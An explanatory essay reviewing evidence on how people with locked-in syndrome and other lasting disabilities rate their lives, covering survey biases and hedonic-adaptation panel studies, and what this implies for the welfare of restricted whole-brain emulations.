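# Locked-in syndrome, hedonic adaptation and the disability paradox as guides to the welfare of brain emulations

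## What are locked-in syndrome, the disability paradox and brain emulation?

Locked-in syndrome (LIS) is a neurological condition in which a person is awake and aware but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Many people with LIS rate their own lives as good, even though most people who hear of the condition think it sounds about as bad as a life can get. The same mismatch occurs across many other disabilities, and researchers call it the disability paradox.

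The mismatch matters for whole-brain emulations, which do not exist yet. Each would be a software model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. A limited emulation would be one with poor senses or hardly any way of acting on anything. Most people who imagine being one feel horror, and they may wrongly assume that the emulation would feel it too. People who have heard that those with LIS do better than expected may make the opposite mistake of supposing that a human-like mind will get used to anything.

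### Locked-in syndrome

The usual cause of locked-in syndrome is a stroke in the pons, the part of the brainstem through which the brain's commands pass to the muscles. *Locked-In Syndrome* (Schiff, 2026) describes paralysis of all four limbs and of the lower cranial nerves, which move the face, tongue and throat, along with damage to the centres that control sideways gaze. The centres for vertical gaze are higher up, in the midbrain, and usually survive, so the person can still look up and down, blink, and answer questions using an agreed code. A stroke in the pons can take away nearly all movement but leave awareness intact because the pathways for touch, and the systems that keep a person awake, run mostly behind the motor tracts there.

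Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, can lead to the same condition more slowly. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* describes the typical course. The diaphragm fails, and the person survives only by accepting a ventilator. They lose the ability to speak, and in some cases they can eventually move only their eyes, then lose control of those too. Few people with ALS reach that stage. Gobert, Merida and colleagues (2025), in *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome*, put the share who have a tracheostomy, the surgical airway that makes long survival possible, at 5% in Europe and 30% in Japan. A stroke locks someone in suddenly, whereas a person with ALS has usually had years of warning and has chosen the ventilator. That difference matters when the two groups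 answer the same questionnaire.

Neurologists distinguish three degrees of LIS by the movement that remains. In classic LIS the person can still blink and move their eyes vertically. In incomplete LIS they have some other movement too, usually slight movement in the fingers or toes, according to *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation*. In the complete locked-in state, also called total LIS, the person cannot move even their eyes at will and cannot communicate by ordinary means.

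These types of LIS are harder to tell apart in actual patients. *Locked‐in syndrome* (Hordila, García‐Bravo and colleagues, 2024) describes a Spanish accountant who had a stroke in 1999, shortly after his wedding. The doctors told the couple that he would only ever move his eyes. His wife noticed other small movements, which the doctor attributed to spasms. She kept pointing them out, and the diagnosis changed from classic to incomplete LIS. The couple then worked out a sheet with the alphabet in four rows. He blinks to choose a row, the other person reads out its letters, and he blinks again to choose one. He called the day they got a system working the best of his life. He can also operate a joystick with one finger, and he has written two books.

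Relatives often recognise locked-in syndrome when clinicians have missed it. *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* (Bonin, Delsemme and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which diagnosis took between two and a half months and several years. In that work, a relative recognised the condition in 55% of cases and the treating physicians in 23%. Until the diagnosis, the people around a conscious patient may believe the patient is unconscious.

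Hearing and sight normally survive, but touch is less certain. Bonin and colleagues state that people with LIS retain it, and 25 of their 51 respondents had felt pain in the previous two weeks, so bodily sensation can persist. However, a systematic review that is also titled *Locked-In Syndrome* lists sensory loss among the features of the condition. Both can be right, because a lesion that extends slightly further back in the pons also damages the sensory pathways. The sources disagree about breathing too. Schiff lists it among the functions lost, while Hordila and colleagues list it among those preserved.

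Voity, Lopez and colleagues (2024) report in *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* that patients tend to recover reading, comprehension of speech, short-term memory and general intellectual function. Many still have some difficulty with complex sentences, mental arithmetic, working memory and impulse control. These difficulties may come partly from damage outside the pons and partly from years of low stimulation and isolation. The usual description of locked-in syndrome as a perfectly intact mind in a motionless body is therefore true of some patients but a simplification for others.

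The complete locked-in state raises a harder problem because the person is conscious by definition, but nobody can confirm this by asking. Adama and Bogdan (2025), in *Assessing consciousness in patients with locked-in syndrome using their EEG*, point out that there is no ground truth to check a test against. Gobert and colleagues examined two people at the end stage of ALS who appeared to be in this state and found brain atrophy, disturbed wakefulness and very low brain metabolism. They suspect that both patients had lost consciousness but acknowledge that they could not prove it.

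LIS is rare, which limits what researchers can learn about it. Norwegian hospitals must refer every case to one national unit. Voity and colleagues cite the unit's 2021 count of 51 people whose LIS had lasted more than six weeks, or about one in 108,000 of Norway's 5.5 million people. Adama and Bogdan give one in 20,000, but the Norwegian figure looks more reliable because it comes from a register.

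### The disability paradox

The name comes from *The disability paradox* (1999), a study of disability in general for which Albrecht and Devlieger held semi-structured interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger wrote that most outside observers would consider such lives undesirable.

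A little over half is a striking figure if one expected almost nobody, but nearly half gave a lower rating, and retellings of the study tend to omit them. Qualitative interviews like these are good for finding out how people explain their lives but poor for estimating how many people in a population would say the same, so 54.3% should not be treated as a precise estimate. Interviews with disabled people also establish only one side of the mismatch, and what outsiders expect has to be measured separately.

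Albrecht and Devlieger argued that quality of life depends on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relations with other people and one's surroundings. People who said that life was good described having this balance, and people who said that life was poor described lacking it, so the explanation covers both groups. But it rests on what people said about themselves in one conversation, and someone who feels well for some other reason may also describe life as balanced. If the explanation is even roughly right, it makes the disability paradox less reassuring about emulations, because a limited emulation might lack a body and a circle of other people.

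The word "paradox" is contestable, and Koch (2000) titled a commentary in the same journal *The illusion of paradox*. The reports are paradoxical only if there was some reason to trust outsiders' expectations. If outsiders are simply bad at judging life with a disability, the finding is a common mistake, and the interesting question is how people come to make it. There is little doubt that the reports and expectations differ. Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, notes that researchers have observed this mismatch in cancer, stroke, arthritis, traumatic brain injury, cerebral palsy and muscular dystrophy.

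### What it means for a life to go well

One common explanation for the good reports is hedonic adaptation, in which a person's well-being returns partly or fully to its earlier level after a lasting change in circumstances. On this view, the boost from winning money fades over time, as does the drop in well-being from losing the use of one's legs. Because adaptation can be partial, someone who has adapted to a disability may still be worse off than before.

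Studies of adaptation mostly measure subjective well-being, meaning people's own reports of how they feel and how they judge their lives. Experienced well-being is how life feels from moment to moment, which researchers can measure by asking people at random times how they feel just then. Evaluated well-being is a person's judgment of their life as a whole. Someone with LIS could, without contradiction, be in pain most afternoons and still sincerely rate their life as good. Albrecht and Devlieger's 54.3% measures evaluated well-being, not how respondents felt from moment to moment.

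Behind the measures lies an older disagreement about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Graham sorts the answers in the way most philosophers do. According to experiential theories, of which hedonism is the best known, a life goes well to the extent that its experiences feel good, with pleasure counting for it and pain against. According to desire theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. According to objective-list theories, certain goods make a life better whatever the person's attitude to them; friendship, knowledge and achievement are the usual candidates. (Graham adds perfectionism, on which the good life is one that develops a person's nature; it sides with the objective list in not leaving the matter to the person's own attitudes.)

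The theories roughly agree about most ordinary lives, so nobody needs to choose between them. They disagree about extremely restricted lives. A contented person who can do almost nothing may be doing well by the first theory, well by the second if their wants have shrunk to match what they can have, and badly by the third.

### Whole-brain emulation

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and nobody knows whether it can be done. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) describes the aim as copying the function of a biological nervous system into software. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Sandberg's procedure, which is to scan a particular brain in detail, build a software model of its physiology from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. If the model is faithful enough, it will have essentially the same causal structure as the original brain, so where one group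 of neurons would have triggered another, their counterparts in the model will do the same.

Questions about an emulation's welfare arise only if it would, or might, feel something. Chomanski sets out the case on each side. The argument in favour is that the brain produces consciousness, brain cells obey physical laws, and a computer can in principle calculate what any system obeying those laws will do. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum objects that consciousness might depend on what neurons are physically like, such as the way they pass information between electrical and chemical form, and a model of whole cells could then miss it. Sandberg treats the matter as unsettled, and regards emulation as a programme for testing its own assumptions.

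If the answer is yes, the emulation would still need sensory input and a body, which the scan does not supply. A living brain receives signals from the eyes, ears and skin and sends commands to the muscles, and the resulting movement changes the signals it receives next. A scan of the brain alone cuts this loop at every nerve that leaves the skull. To restore it, someone would have to supply incoming signals in the form that a retina or an inner ear would have sent them, along with a simulated body or a robot that turns the model's motor output into movement and feeds back the sensory results. Leaving the inputs blank would not be neutral, because a healthy retina keeps firing in the dark and few brains have ever received a flat zero on the optic nerve.

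An early emulation could plausibly have few senses and few ways to act. The brain model is the difficult part and would probably get most of the effort. A rich virtual world takes computing power. A model that ran at a hundredth of normal speed could hardly hold a conversation, even with good simulated hearing. The builders might also only want to test whether the emulation runs, and connect just one or two channels to find out. These are conjectures about projects that do not exist, but none of them assumes malice or even unusual carelessness.

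The restriction would differ in origin from one caused by a stroke. Chomanski's main theme is that an emulation would be at the mercy of whoever runs it, because anyone with access to the system could alter, copy or erase it, and its whole surroundings would depend on other people's decisions. Nobody chooses the damage that a stroke does to the pons, but a missing camera feed would result from somebody's choice or oversight, and that person could usually restore it.

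### The argument from LIS to emulation

With these pieces in place, the argument for discounting the horror runs as follows.

1. People living under extreme physical restriction often report that their lives are good.
2. Outsiders fail to predict this, and expect misery.
3. An emulation of a human brain would share the psychology that lies behind those reports.
4. So outsiders' intuitions about the welfare of a limited emulation deserve little weight.

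The first two premises are empirical, and surveys can test them. The argument depends mostly on the third, which is ambiguous. An emulation might well inherit the capacity to adapt, since that capacity is presumably somewhere in the brain, but it would not necessarily inherit the conditions in which people have used it. Copying the Spanish accountant's brain would not copy the wife who refused to take the doctor's word, his letter sheet, his computer or the readers of his books.

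Accepting all three premises removes one reason for thinking that a limited emulation would be wretched, but it gives no reason for thinking that the emulation would be content. Similarly, learning that a thermometer is broken removes a reason to believe its reading of frost, but it is not evidence of warm weather.

Graham has already made an argument of the same form about real people. Patients with cognitive motor dissociation (CMD) show no response at the bedside, but brain recordings can detect them following commands, such as to imagine playing tennis. Several bioethicists have concluded that being allowed to die might be in these patients' interests. Graham replies that healthy people are generally poor judges of life with severe disability and are likely to be even worse judges of a condition this unfamiliar, so nobody should simply presume that these lives are not worth living. Graham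 concedes that other disabled people's reports of living well do not guarantee that patients with CMD would say the same if they could.

Part of Graham's case is that ending a life normally harms the person living it, so the burden of proof falls on those who say a particular life is better ended. That reasoning would apply fairly well to a proposal to switch off a running emulation. It doesn't help someone decide whether to start one, because not starting it would not end anyone's life.

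## How do people with locked-in syndrome rate their own lives?

The most quoted figures come from France, where ALIS, an association for people with LIS and their families, has helped several research teams write to its members. In January 2008, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 168 members, and 65 returned answers complete enough to analyse (*A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, 2011). The researchers classed 47 of them as happy (72%) and 18 as unhappy (28%).

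Everyone in Bruno's sample had been locked in for more than a year after damage to the blood supply of the brainstem, typically for about eight years and in one case for 28. Nearly two-thirds lived at home, and the same share had a partner. Many had recovered some function, with 55% regaining some speech and 70% some movement in a limb. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023), a review of 13 studies, reports that 36% of the sample could produce sentences, 19% could produce only words and 45% could not speak. So most of the respondents had incomplete LIS, unlike the motionless person blinking at an alphabet board whom most readers of the 72% figure probably imagine.

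### The scale behind the figures

People with LIS rated their lives using the Anamnestic Comparative Self-Assessment (ACSA), a single question. The person recalls the best period of their life before LIS, which counts as +5, and the worst period they have ever been through, which counts as −5, then places their present life between the two. Someone who communicates by blinking can answer it quickly, whereas a long questionnaire can take them hours.

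Bruno and colleagues chose the ACSA because people with a severe condition who are asked how satisfied they are may answer "quite, considering", and compare themselves with other patients. On the ACSA, they compare their present life with the best and worst times in their own past, so a score of +3 should mean that life now is much closer to the best than to the worst. The scale therefore measures evaluated well-being, and people decide for themselves whether "best" means most pleasant or most worthwhile.

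Memory can distort both ends of the scale. People with paraplegia tend to recall their past as happier than other people recall theirs. If people with LIS do the same, they set +5 too high and rate their present lives too low. The −5 end may make ratings too high, because the worst period of many respondents' lives was presumably the first few months of LIS, and anyone who uses those months as −5 will rate almost anything since then as an improvement.

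Bruno and colleagues counted every rating from 0 upwards as happy. Zero is the midpoint, so this cutoff separates people whose lives are nearer their best from people whose lives are nearer their worst. But a rating of exactly 0 means only that life is halfway between the two, which few people would call happiness. A cutoff at +1 would have been just as reasonable. The happy group had a median of +3, so at least 24 of the 65 respondents chose +3 or higher and would count as happy under any reasonable cutoff. The unhappy group had a median of −4, so at least nine people rated their lives at −4 or −5, about as bad as anything they could remember.

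### The less quoted answers

Although most respondents said they were happy, their other answers on the same questionnaire were more mixed. Only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important. On an index of how far people had returned to normal life, 51% had severe restrictions and the rest had mild to moderate ones. Yet 82% were comfortable with their personal relationships, and only 12% were dissatisfied with their recreation, although 40% were dissatisfied with their social life. Many evidently had little to do that mattered to them but did not much mind how they spent their leisure.

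More strikingly, 58% did not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped. Only 14% of the unhappy group wanted resuscitation, as one would expect, but only about half of the happy group did, and Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the happy group's answers harder to interpret. People might refuse resuscitation without wanting to die. They might be glad of the life they have and still dread a second brain injury, or feel that a natural end would be acceptable when it came. Nobody can tell how much of the 58% is due to LIS without knowing how many healthy French people of the same age would refuse resuscitation.

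People without LIS have given a similar figure in answer to a different question. *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end-of-life issues* covered 3,332 people attending conferences, about half of them clinicians, and 56% said they would not wish to be kept alive in LIS. The French respondents were instead asked about being resuscitated after a cardiac arrest, and most of them seem to have accepted continuing to live in LIS.

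Only four of the 59 people who answered the question about euthanasia, or 7%, currently wished for it. French law did not permit it, which may have discouraged some people from asking. Many more had considered it at some point: Yoshiki and colleagues give 53% for those who had envisaged euthanasia, and 32% for those who had suicidal thoughts at least occasionally. (Their abstract has a range of 27% to 68% for thoughts of suicide and euthanasia across studies. The 68% looks like a slip, because it matches the share of Bruno's respondents who *never* had suicidal thoughts.)

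### The people who did not answer

Of the 168 people invited, 77 never replied. Another 26 replied but left out answers the analysis needed. Of these, 21 skipped the ACSA, and five gave an ACSA rating but skipped the questions about returning to normal life. The analysis therefore covered 65 people, considerably fewer than the 103 it left out.

If all 103 people who did not respond were unhappy, then 47 of the 168 people invited were happy, or 28%. If all 103 were happy, the figure is 150 of 168, or 89%. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey data are compatible with anything in between. For a majority of those invited to have been happy, at least 38 of the 103 non-responders must have been happy, or 37%, which is about half the rate among the people who did answer. There would therefore still be a happy majority if the non-responders were much less likely to be happy than the responders,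 but not if hardly any of them were happy.

Several things suggest that the missing people were worse off. Those who replied but left out the ratings were in more pain and had less education than those in the analysed sample, both of which usually go with lower satisfaction. Bruno and colleagues also suspect that some people did not reply because their lives were going badly. Everyone they wrote to belonged to the patients' association ALIS, which suggests a stable condition and some contact with the world. The survey therefore missed people with LIS who had never heard of ALIS or had nobody to enrol them.

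Most respondents needed a helper to fill in the form, often someone they depended on for food, washing and everything else. Bruno and colleagues asked in writing that helpers not influence the answers, but it is still hard to tell someone who cares for you that your life is miserable. Bonin and colleagues later surveyed members of the same association and found some evidence that people with LIS keep things back, since 13 of the 25 people in pain had not told anyone about it. They point out that spelling out words takes a lot of concentration, so some of this silence may come from fatigue as much as from tact.

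Bruno and colleagues concluded that most of these biases would make people with LIS look happier than they are, which seems right. The nostalgia effect would make them look less happy than they are, but nothing suggests that it is large enough to cancel the other biases.

Survival could bias the results too. Respondents who had been locked in for longer were happier. Adaptation is the natural explanation, but each person answered only once, so the same pattern would appear if nobody's happiness changed and unhappy people died sooner. Bruno and colleagues raise this possibility, suggesting that unhappy patients might be more prone to complications, that doctors might treat those complications less vigorously, and that more of these patients might choose to stop treatment. The answers about resuscitation also suggest that a cardiac arrest would be more likely to kill someone in the unhappy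 group.

### Following the same people for six years

Surveying the same people twice avoids part of this problem. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) did this with ALIS members for *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*. They sent questionnaires to 197 people in 2007 and got 67 back. In 2013 they wrote to those 67 again and got 39 back.

In 2007 only 46 people filled in the ACSA. Their median was 1.5, and about a quarter rated their lives at −3 or worse. In 2013 the median was 3.0, but the two medians come from partly different people, so the rise is not good evidence that individuals improved. Only 30 people gave a rating both times. Eleven of them rated their lives higher in 2013, ten gave the same rating and nine rated their lives lower, and the overall change was not statistically significant.

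Rousseau and colleagues combine the first two groups and report that 70% had a stable or improved quality of life. This is accurate but easy to misread, because a person who answered −4 in both years counts as stable. The figure is evidence that ratings did not generally collapse over six years, but it is weak evidence of how many people were doing well. Those 30 people were also only 15% of the 197 the team first approached.

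The follow-up weakens the survival explanation somewhat. Rousseau and colleagues knew of only two deaths in the six years, and they cite a ten-year survival rate of 83% for people whose LIS has stabilised. With so few deaths, it would take a very long time for deaths among unhappy people to produce the pattern that Bruno found. Mortality is much higher early on. Rousseau and colleagues cite an older review in which 87% of people with LIS from a vascular cause died within four months. Better care has since reduced that mortality, but everyone in these surveys had survived that period, and nobody knows how those who died would have rated their lives.

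Over longer periods, few reports come from the patients themselves. Doble, Haig and colleagues (2003), in *Impairment, activity, participation, life satisfaction, and survival in persons with locked-in syndrome*, followed up 29 people after 11 years. Sixteen had died. The researchers interviewed one surviving patient by telephone and interviewed the carers of 11 others.

The two French surveys are probably not independent of each other. Both teams wrote to members of the same association within about a year, using the same well-being scale and the same index of return to normal life. Neither team reports whether the same people answered both times, and Bruno's questionnaires were anonymous. Bruno's respondents had all had brainstem vascular accidents, while eight of Rousseau's had LIS from an injury, and Rousseau excluded people who had recovered a lot of movement. But LIS is so rare, and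 the invitation lists were so similar in size, that many people were probably on both. Adding the 65 respondents to the 46 would probably count some people twice.

The surveys also disagree about resuscitation. In 2007, 67% of Rousseau's respondents would have wanted it, against 42% in Bruno's survey. The wording or the mix of respondents may explain the gap, but some people also changed their minds. Of 23 people who wanted resuscitation in 2007 and answered again in 2013, only 15 still wanted it, so a single answer to this question is a poor guide to a person's settled view.

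Rousseau's team admits that they did not record whether the patient answered the questionnaire or a carer answered on the patient's behalf, which further weakens their data.

### People locked in by ALS

Interviewing people directly avoids that uncertainty. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, visited people with ALS in their homes across Poland. They emailed the carers of 103 people in the locked-in state through a patients' organisation. The carers of 25 responded, and the team interviewed 19 people. Nine typed their answers with an eye-tracker by looking at letters on a screen, six blinked, three did both, and one could still speak a little. Each interview lasted three to four hours, with breaks.

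The median ACSA rating was 1. Eleven people (58%) gave ratings above zero and eight gave ratings below it. On a second questionnaire, the SEIQoL-DW, 17 of the same 19 people (89%) scored above 50%, which counts as satisfactory. The SEIQoL-DW lets people name the five areas of life that matter most to them, weight them, and rate their satisfaction with each. Someone who no longer lists sport or work among the five does not score lower for being unable to do them. Since the same people gave both sets of answers in the same interview, neither 58% nor 89% should be treated as the definitive share of people with LIS who live well. Part of the gap may come from response shift, a change in a person's standards or priorities that alters their answers.

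About a quarter (26%) had clinically relevant depression, and another 47% had low mood below that threshold. Two of the 19 had a clinically significant wish for a hastened death. All five people with no measurable physical function reported a positive quality of life and no clinical depression. However, Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues warn that their sample was too small and varied too little in disability for reliable statistics.

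Seventeen of the 19 were on invasive ventilation, through a tracheostomy, and all 17 would choose it again. The other two had refused it, used a mask instead, and stood by that choice. Twelve of the 17 had received the ventilator in an emergency, seven of them without having been told about it beforehand. These twelve were no less happy than the people who had planned it, so the good ratings can't come only from unusually determined people who knew what they were choosing. But under Polish law they could not have the ventilator withdrawn, and people may accept a situation more readily when they cannot undo it.

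In countries where people can stop ventilation, surveys miss those who have done so. *Ethical challenges in treatment-goal transitions in invasively ventilated ALS* describes a German group whose long-term ventilation had been withdrawn, 41% of whom had partly or completely lost the use of their eye muscles. Losing the ability to communicate is a recognised reason for stopping, so a survey in such a country would tend to miss people whose lives may have become intolerable to them. The Polish sample avoids this bias but has others. It includes only people who survived long enough to become locked in, all of whom had a carer living with them, and the carers who answered the email were probably among the more committed.

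The Polish team also asked carers to guess how the patients would answer. The carers significantly overestimated how depressed the patients were (p = 0.004). They also guessed a lower quality of life than the patients reported, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.20). The paper's abstract combines the two results into the claim that carers significantly underestimated patients' well-being, which makes the evidence on quality of life look stronger than it is.

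### Other studies, and newer ones

Yoshiki and colleagues judged the results "reasonable" in most of the 13 studies they reviewed, meaning that people with LIS scored about as well as the reference population or the questionnaire's own standard. The studies used 17 different instruments, and the choice of instrument can determine the result. Studies that used the Beck Depression Inventory, which includes symptoms that paralysis itself can produce, tended to find depression, while those that used a scale designed for ALS mostly did not.

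*Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation* identified ten people nationwide, four of whom took part in the stage that covered quality of life. Three of the four scored below zero on the EQ-5D, a health questionnaire on which negative scores mean a state worse than death. But none of them had told the researchers that they would rather be dead. The EQ-5D asks people to describe their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood, and its scoring usually relies on how members of the general public value each combination of answers. Total paralysis gets a very low score because the public thinks it would be terrible.

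Rousseau and colleagues found that people with LIS rated their lives lower on the ACSA than people with whiplash injuries had in earlier work, but higher than people with facial prostheses or a new diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. In 2019 Bernheim, who worked on the 2008 survey, presented results for about 2,500 patients with a wide range of conditions, and those with LIS were among the groups with poor ratings. Yoshiki and colleagues doubt that the scale suits such comparisons, because each person defines their own +5 and −5.

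Newer publications have added more individual stories than numbers. The Spanish accountant interviewed by Hordila and colleagues described himself as generally happy and gave his computer much of the credit. He had also chosen to move into a residential home because he felt he was a burden on his wife and parents. *Multidisciplinary rehabilitation and eye tracker-assisted communication in locked-in syndrome*, published in August 2026, also reports a single case. Such cases are good evidence of what is possible for one person with good support, but they don't show how common it is.

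The study most likely to give a representative answer is Sunnaas Rehabilitation Hospital's *How I live my Locked-in Life*, which covers everyone on Norway's national register. Its organisers criticise earlier research for the small samples, low participation and answers given through other people described above. They have published on the patients' medical condition, but as of May 2024 they had listed no results on quality of life.

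### What separates the happy from the unhappy

In Bruno's survey, a longer time in LIS, freedom from anxiety and some recovery of speech were each associated with happiness after the researchers adjusted for the other factors. Religion, income, education, living at home and having a partner were among the factors that did not distinguish the happy and unhappy groups. Everything the researchers measured accounted for only 38% of the variation in well-being. They had no data on personality, which they suggest may explain part of the rest.

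The evidence on whether well-being improves with time is mixed. Yoshiki and colleagues found four studies of the question. Two linked longer LIS with better well-being, and two found no relation. In one of the latter two, Rousseau's study of 39 people, the correlation ran in the same direction but was too weak to be significant. Hardly anyone has studied the first months. Corallo and colleagues assessed 15 people a month after their strokes and again three months later, and average anxiety fell from 21 to 16 on a standard scale. The patients also learned to use a communication aid in those three months, so either time or the aid could have been responsible. Bruno and colleagues nevertheless thought the link with time strong enough to propose a waiting period before anyone acts on a newly locked-in patient's request to die.

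Anxiety was common even among people who had been locked in for years. In Bruno's sample, 54% reported moderate anxiety and 13% extreme anxiety. It is unclear whether anxiety causes unhappiness in people with LIS or is part of it, but doctors can treat anxiety. There is no good evidence that it fades without treatment. Yoshiki and colleagues write that the share of people with anxiety and mood disorders fell from 55% to 31% over the six years of Rousseau's study, but Rousseau and colleagues report the 31% as the share who *developed* such a disorder during that time.

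Speech is linked to quality of life in ALS as well as after stroke. *Innovation, Adaptation, and Human Dignity in Assistive Robotics in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* reports that quality of life with the disease is generally independent of physical function, except that people with impaired speech report a lower quality of life. This is probably because speech keeps relationships going.

How people communicate without speech may matter as well. In 2013, Rousseau's respondents who relied on a yes-no code had a median ACSA rating of 2, against 3 for those who did not. A person with only yes and no depends on somebody else to think of the right question, and can't raise a new subject or make a joke. But the difference disappeared once the researchers took suicidal thoughts into account, and with so few people it may have been chance. People who used an electronic device to communicate had a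 median of 1.5, against 3 for people who didn't, though this difference was not significant. The devices are unlikely to have made anyone unhappy. People who can talk don't need one, so the comparison may be another sign of how much recovering speech matters.

Getting around seems to matter more than being able to move. Apart from speech, the happy and unhappy people in Bruno's survey were in similar physical condition, but the unhappy were more often dissatisfied with their mobility in the community and their recreation. In Rousseau's study, people who could drive their own electric wheelchair in 2007 had a median rating of 3 six years later, compared with −0.5 for those who could not. That gap is larger than the one for the yes-no code, but it narrowly missed significance and did not hold after adjustment. Based on their survey, Bruno and colleagues recommend extra help with mobility and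 recreation. This help would be worth giving anyway, but unhappy people may well be dissatisfied with their outings because they are unhappy, in which case more outings would do little to cheer them up.

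## How fully do people adapt to a lasting disability?

*Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), a small American study, found that people paralysed in accidents were less happy than a comparison group. It is nevertheless the usual source of the popular claim that they end up no less happy than anyone else. It is also the usual source of the claim that lottery winners end up no happier. The study compared 22 winners, 22 people who had not won, and 29 people with paralysis after an accident. On a scale from 0 to 5, the people with paralysis rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average, against 3.82 for those who had not won, a statistically significant difference.

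*Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) puts the gap at about 0.75 standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the answers follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of the comparison group were happier than the average person with paralysis. *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB*, a textbook chapter from Replication Index, quotes a 1984 review in which Diener himself wrote that quadriplegics were "no less happy" than other people. That claim probably helped the popular version to spread.

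The study is poor evidence for or against long-term adaptation. The accidents had happened only one month to one year earlier, and the World Database of Happiness lists the 29 accident victims as full-time patients of a rehabilitation institute. Nobody measured their happiness before the accident or followed up five years later.

Brickman and colleagues tested the theory that people judge their circumstances against what they are used to. The theory predicts habituation, in which a feeling fades as its cause becomes routine, so a winner's new pleasures lose their value. It also predicts contrast, in which one experience changes how others seem, so an ordinary breakfast is a bit dull after a huge win. The winners did take less pleasure in everyday events than the comparison group. Contrast also predicts that a terrible accident should make everyday events more enjoyable, but it did not. The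 people with paralysis compared the present with an idealised memory of their life before the accident, and this nostalgia effect did not make them happier. Contrast can therefore prolong unhappiness when people remember a better life.

An average of 2.96 is above the middle of the scale, but this does not by itself show adaptation, because, as Diener and colleagues point out, most people score above the middle. In one round of the World Values Survey, 80% of respondents called themselves very or quite happy. Diener and colleagues also argue that when people are happier than outsiders expected, this mainly shows that the outsiders were wrong. To show adaptation, researchers have to compare people with others who have not had the same misfortune, and preferably with their own earlier selves. The LIS surveys could not compare people with their earlier selves, because they first reached them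 after they had become locked in.

### Following people from before the disability

In panel studies, researchers interview the same people every year or so, whatever happens to them. By the time some of these people become disabled, the researchers already have several years of their answers.

The psychologist Richard Lucas (2007) used two such panels. The German panel included 679 people who acquired a lasting disability, with about seven years of data on either side of its onset, and the British panel included 272, with shorter records. Their happiness fell by 0.40 to 1.27 SD and recovered little afterwards. A fall of 0.40 SD would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 34th percentile, and a fall of 1.27 SD to about the 10th.

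Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, analysed the same British panel and found considerably more recovery. They counted respondents as disabled if long-term sickness or disability, by their own report, kept them out of work. The disability was severe if respondents were also unable to do at least one of four activities (housework, climbing stairs, dressing and walking for ten minutes) and moderate otherwise. Moderate disability initially lowered life satisfaction by about 0.41 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but the loss was about 0.20 points for people who had also been disabled throughout the previous three years. For severe disability, the loss fell from 0.60 points to about 0.41. They therefore estimate adaptation at roughly 50% for moderate disability and 30% for severe disability.

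Oswald and Powdthavee had at least five consecutive years of answers from 61 people who became disabled. The group's raw average life satisfaction was about 4.8 in the two years before onset, 3.7 in the year of onset and 4.1 two years later. The few people whose disability came from an accident lost nearly two points and regained slightly more than half of that within two years.

Pagán-Rodríguez (2011), in *Onset of disability and life satisfaction*, found full adaptation among German men aged 21 to 58. Those who became disabled eventually returned to the same life satisfaction as those who did not. Ta (2019), reviewing this literature in *Adaptation To Disability*, reports that the return took six years or more in one of Pagán-Rodríguez's analyses and five years in another.

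*Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* (Stockel, 2023) studied 9,543 people in the UK who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their life satisfaction and their ratings of their own health both fell sharply at onset. Both losses then shrank, but the loss in life satisfaction shrank more. This is evidence of adaptation, because if people had simply got better, their health ratings would probably have recovered at least as much as their satisfaction.

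### Why the results differ

Differences between countries cannot explain the disagreement. Lucas and Pagán-Rodríguez used the same German panel but reached nearly opposite conclusions, and Ta used the same UK survey as Stockel but found no adaptation in the sample as a whole.

Some of the difference comes from who counts as disabled. Ta included anyone reporting a long-standing impairment, illness or disability, which gave 124,417 yearly reports of disability. The work-based question Oswald and Powdthavee used would have given only 12,789. Many of the extra people presumably had milder conditions, and the average loss at onset was only 0.10 points on the same seven-point scale. Ta also adjusted for employment and income, so unhappiness from losing a job would not count as an effect of disability.

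Studies also differ in whether they include people whose disability was temporary. Köhler and Vanhoutte (2024) followed more than 3,500 older Europeans who had begun to have difficulty with everyday activities such as dressing. Those whose difficulty was temporary returned to their earlier well-being, while those whose difficulty lasted had a pronounced decline and adapted much less. A study that mixes these groups will count some people who got better as having adapted. According to Ta, Lucas kept only people who stayed disabled for at least three years, which may partly explain why he found so little adaptation.

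Age and worsening illness probably matter too. Replication Index points out that many of the people in Lucas's study were older adults whose disability may have been one stage in a general decline towards death. Their circumstances kept getting worse, so their lack of recovery is weak evidence of how a young person would adjust to a stable injury. The men in Pagán-Rodríguez's study were all of working age. Ta found some recovery among people who became disabled before 45, but none in the older groups. The oldest group had the smallest initial loss, perhaps because people expect some disability in old age.

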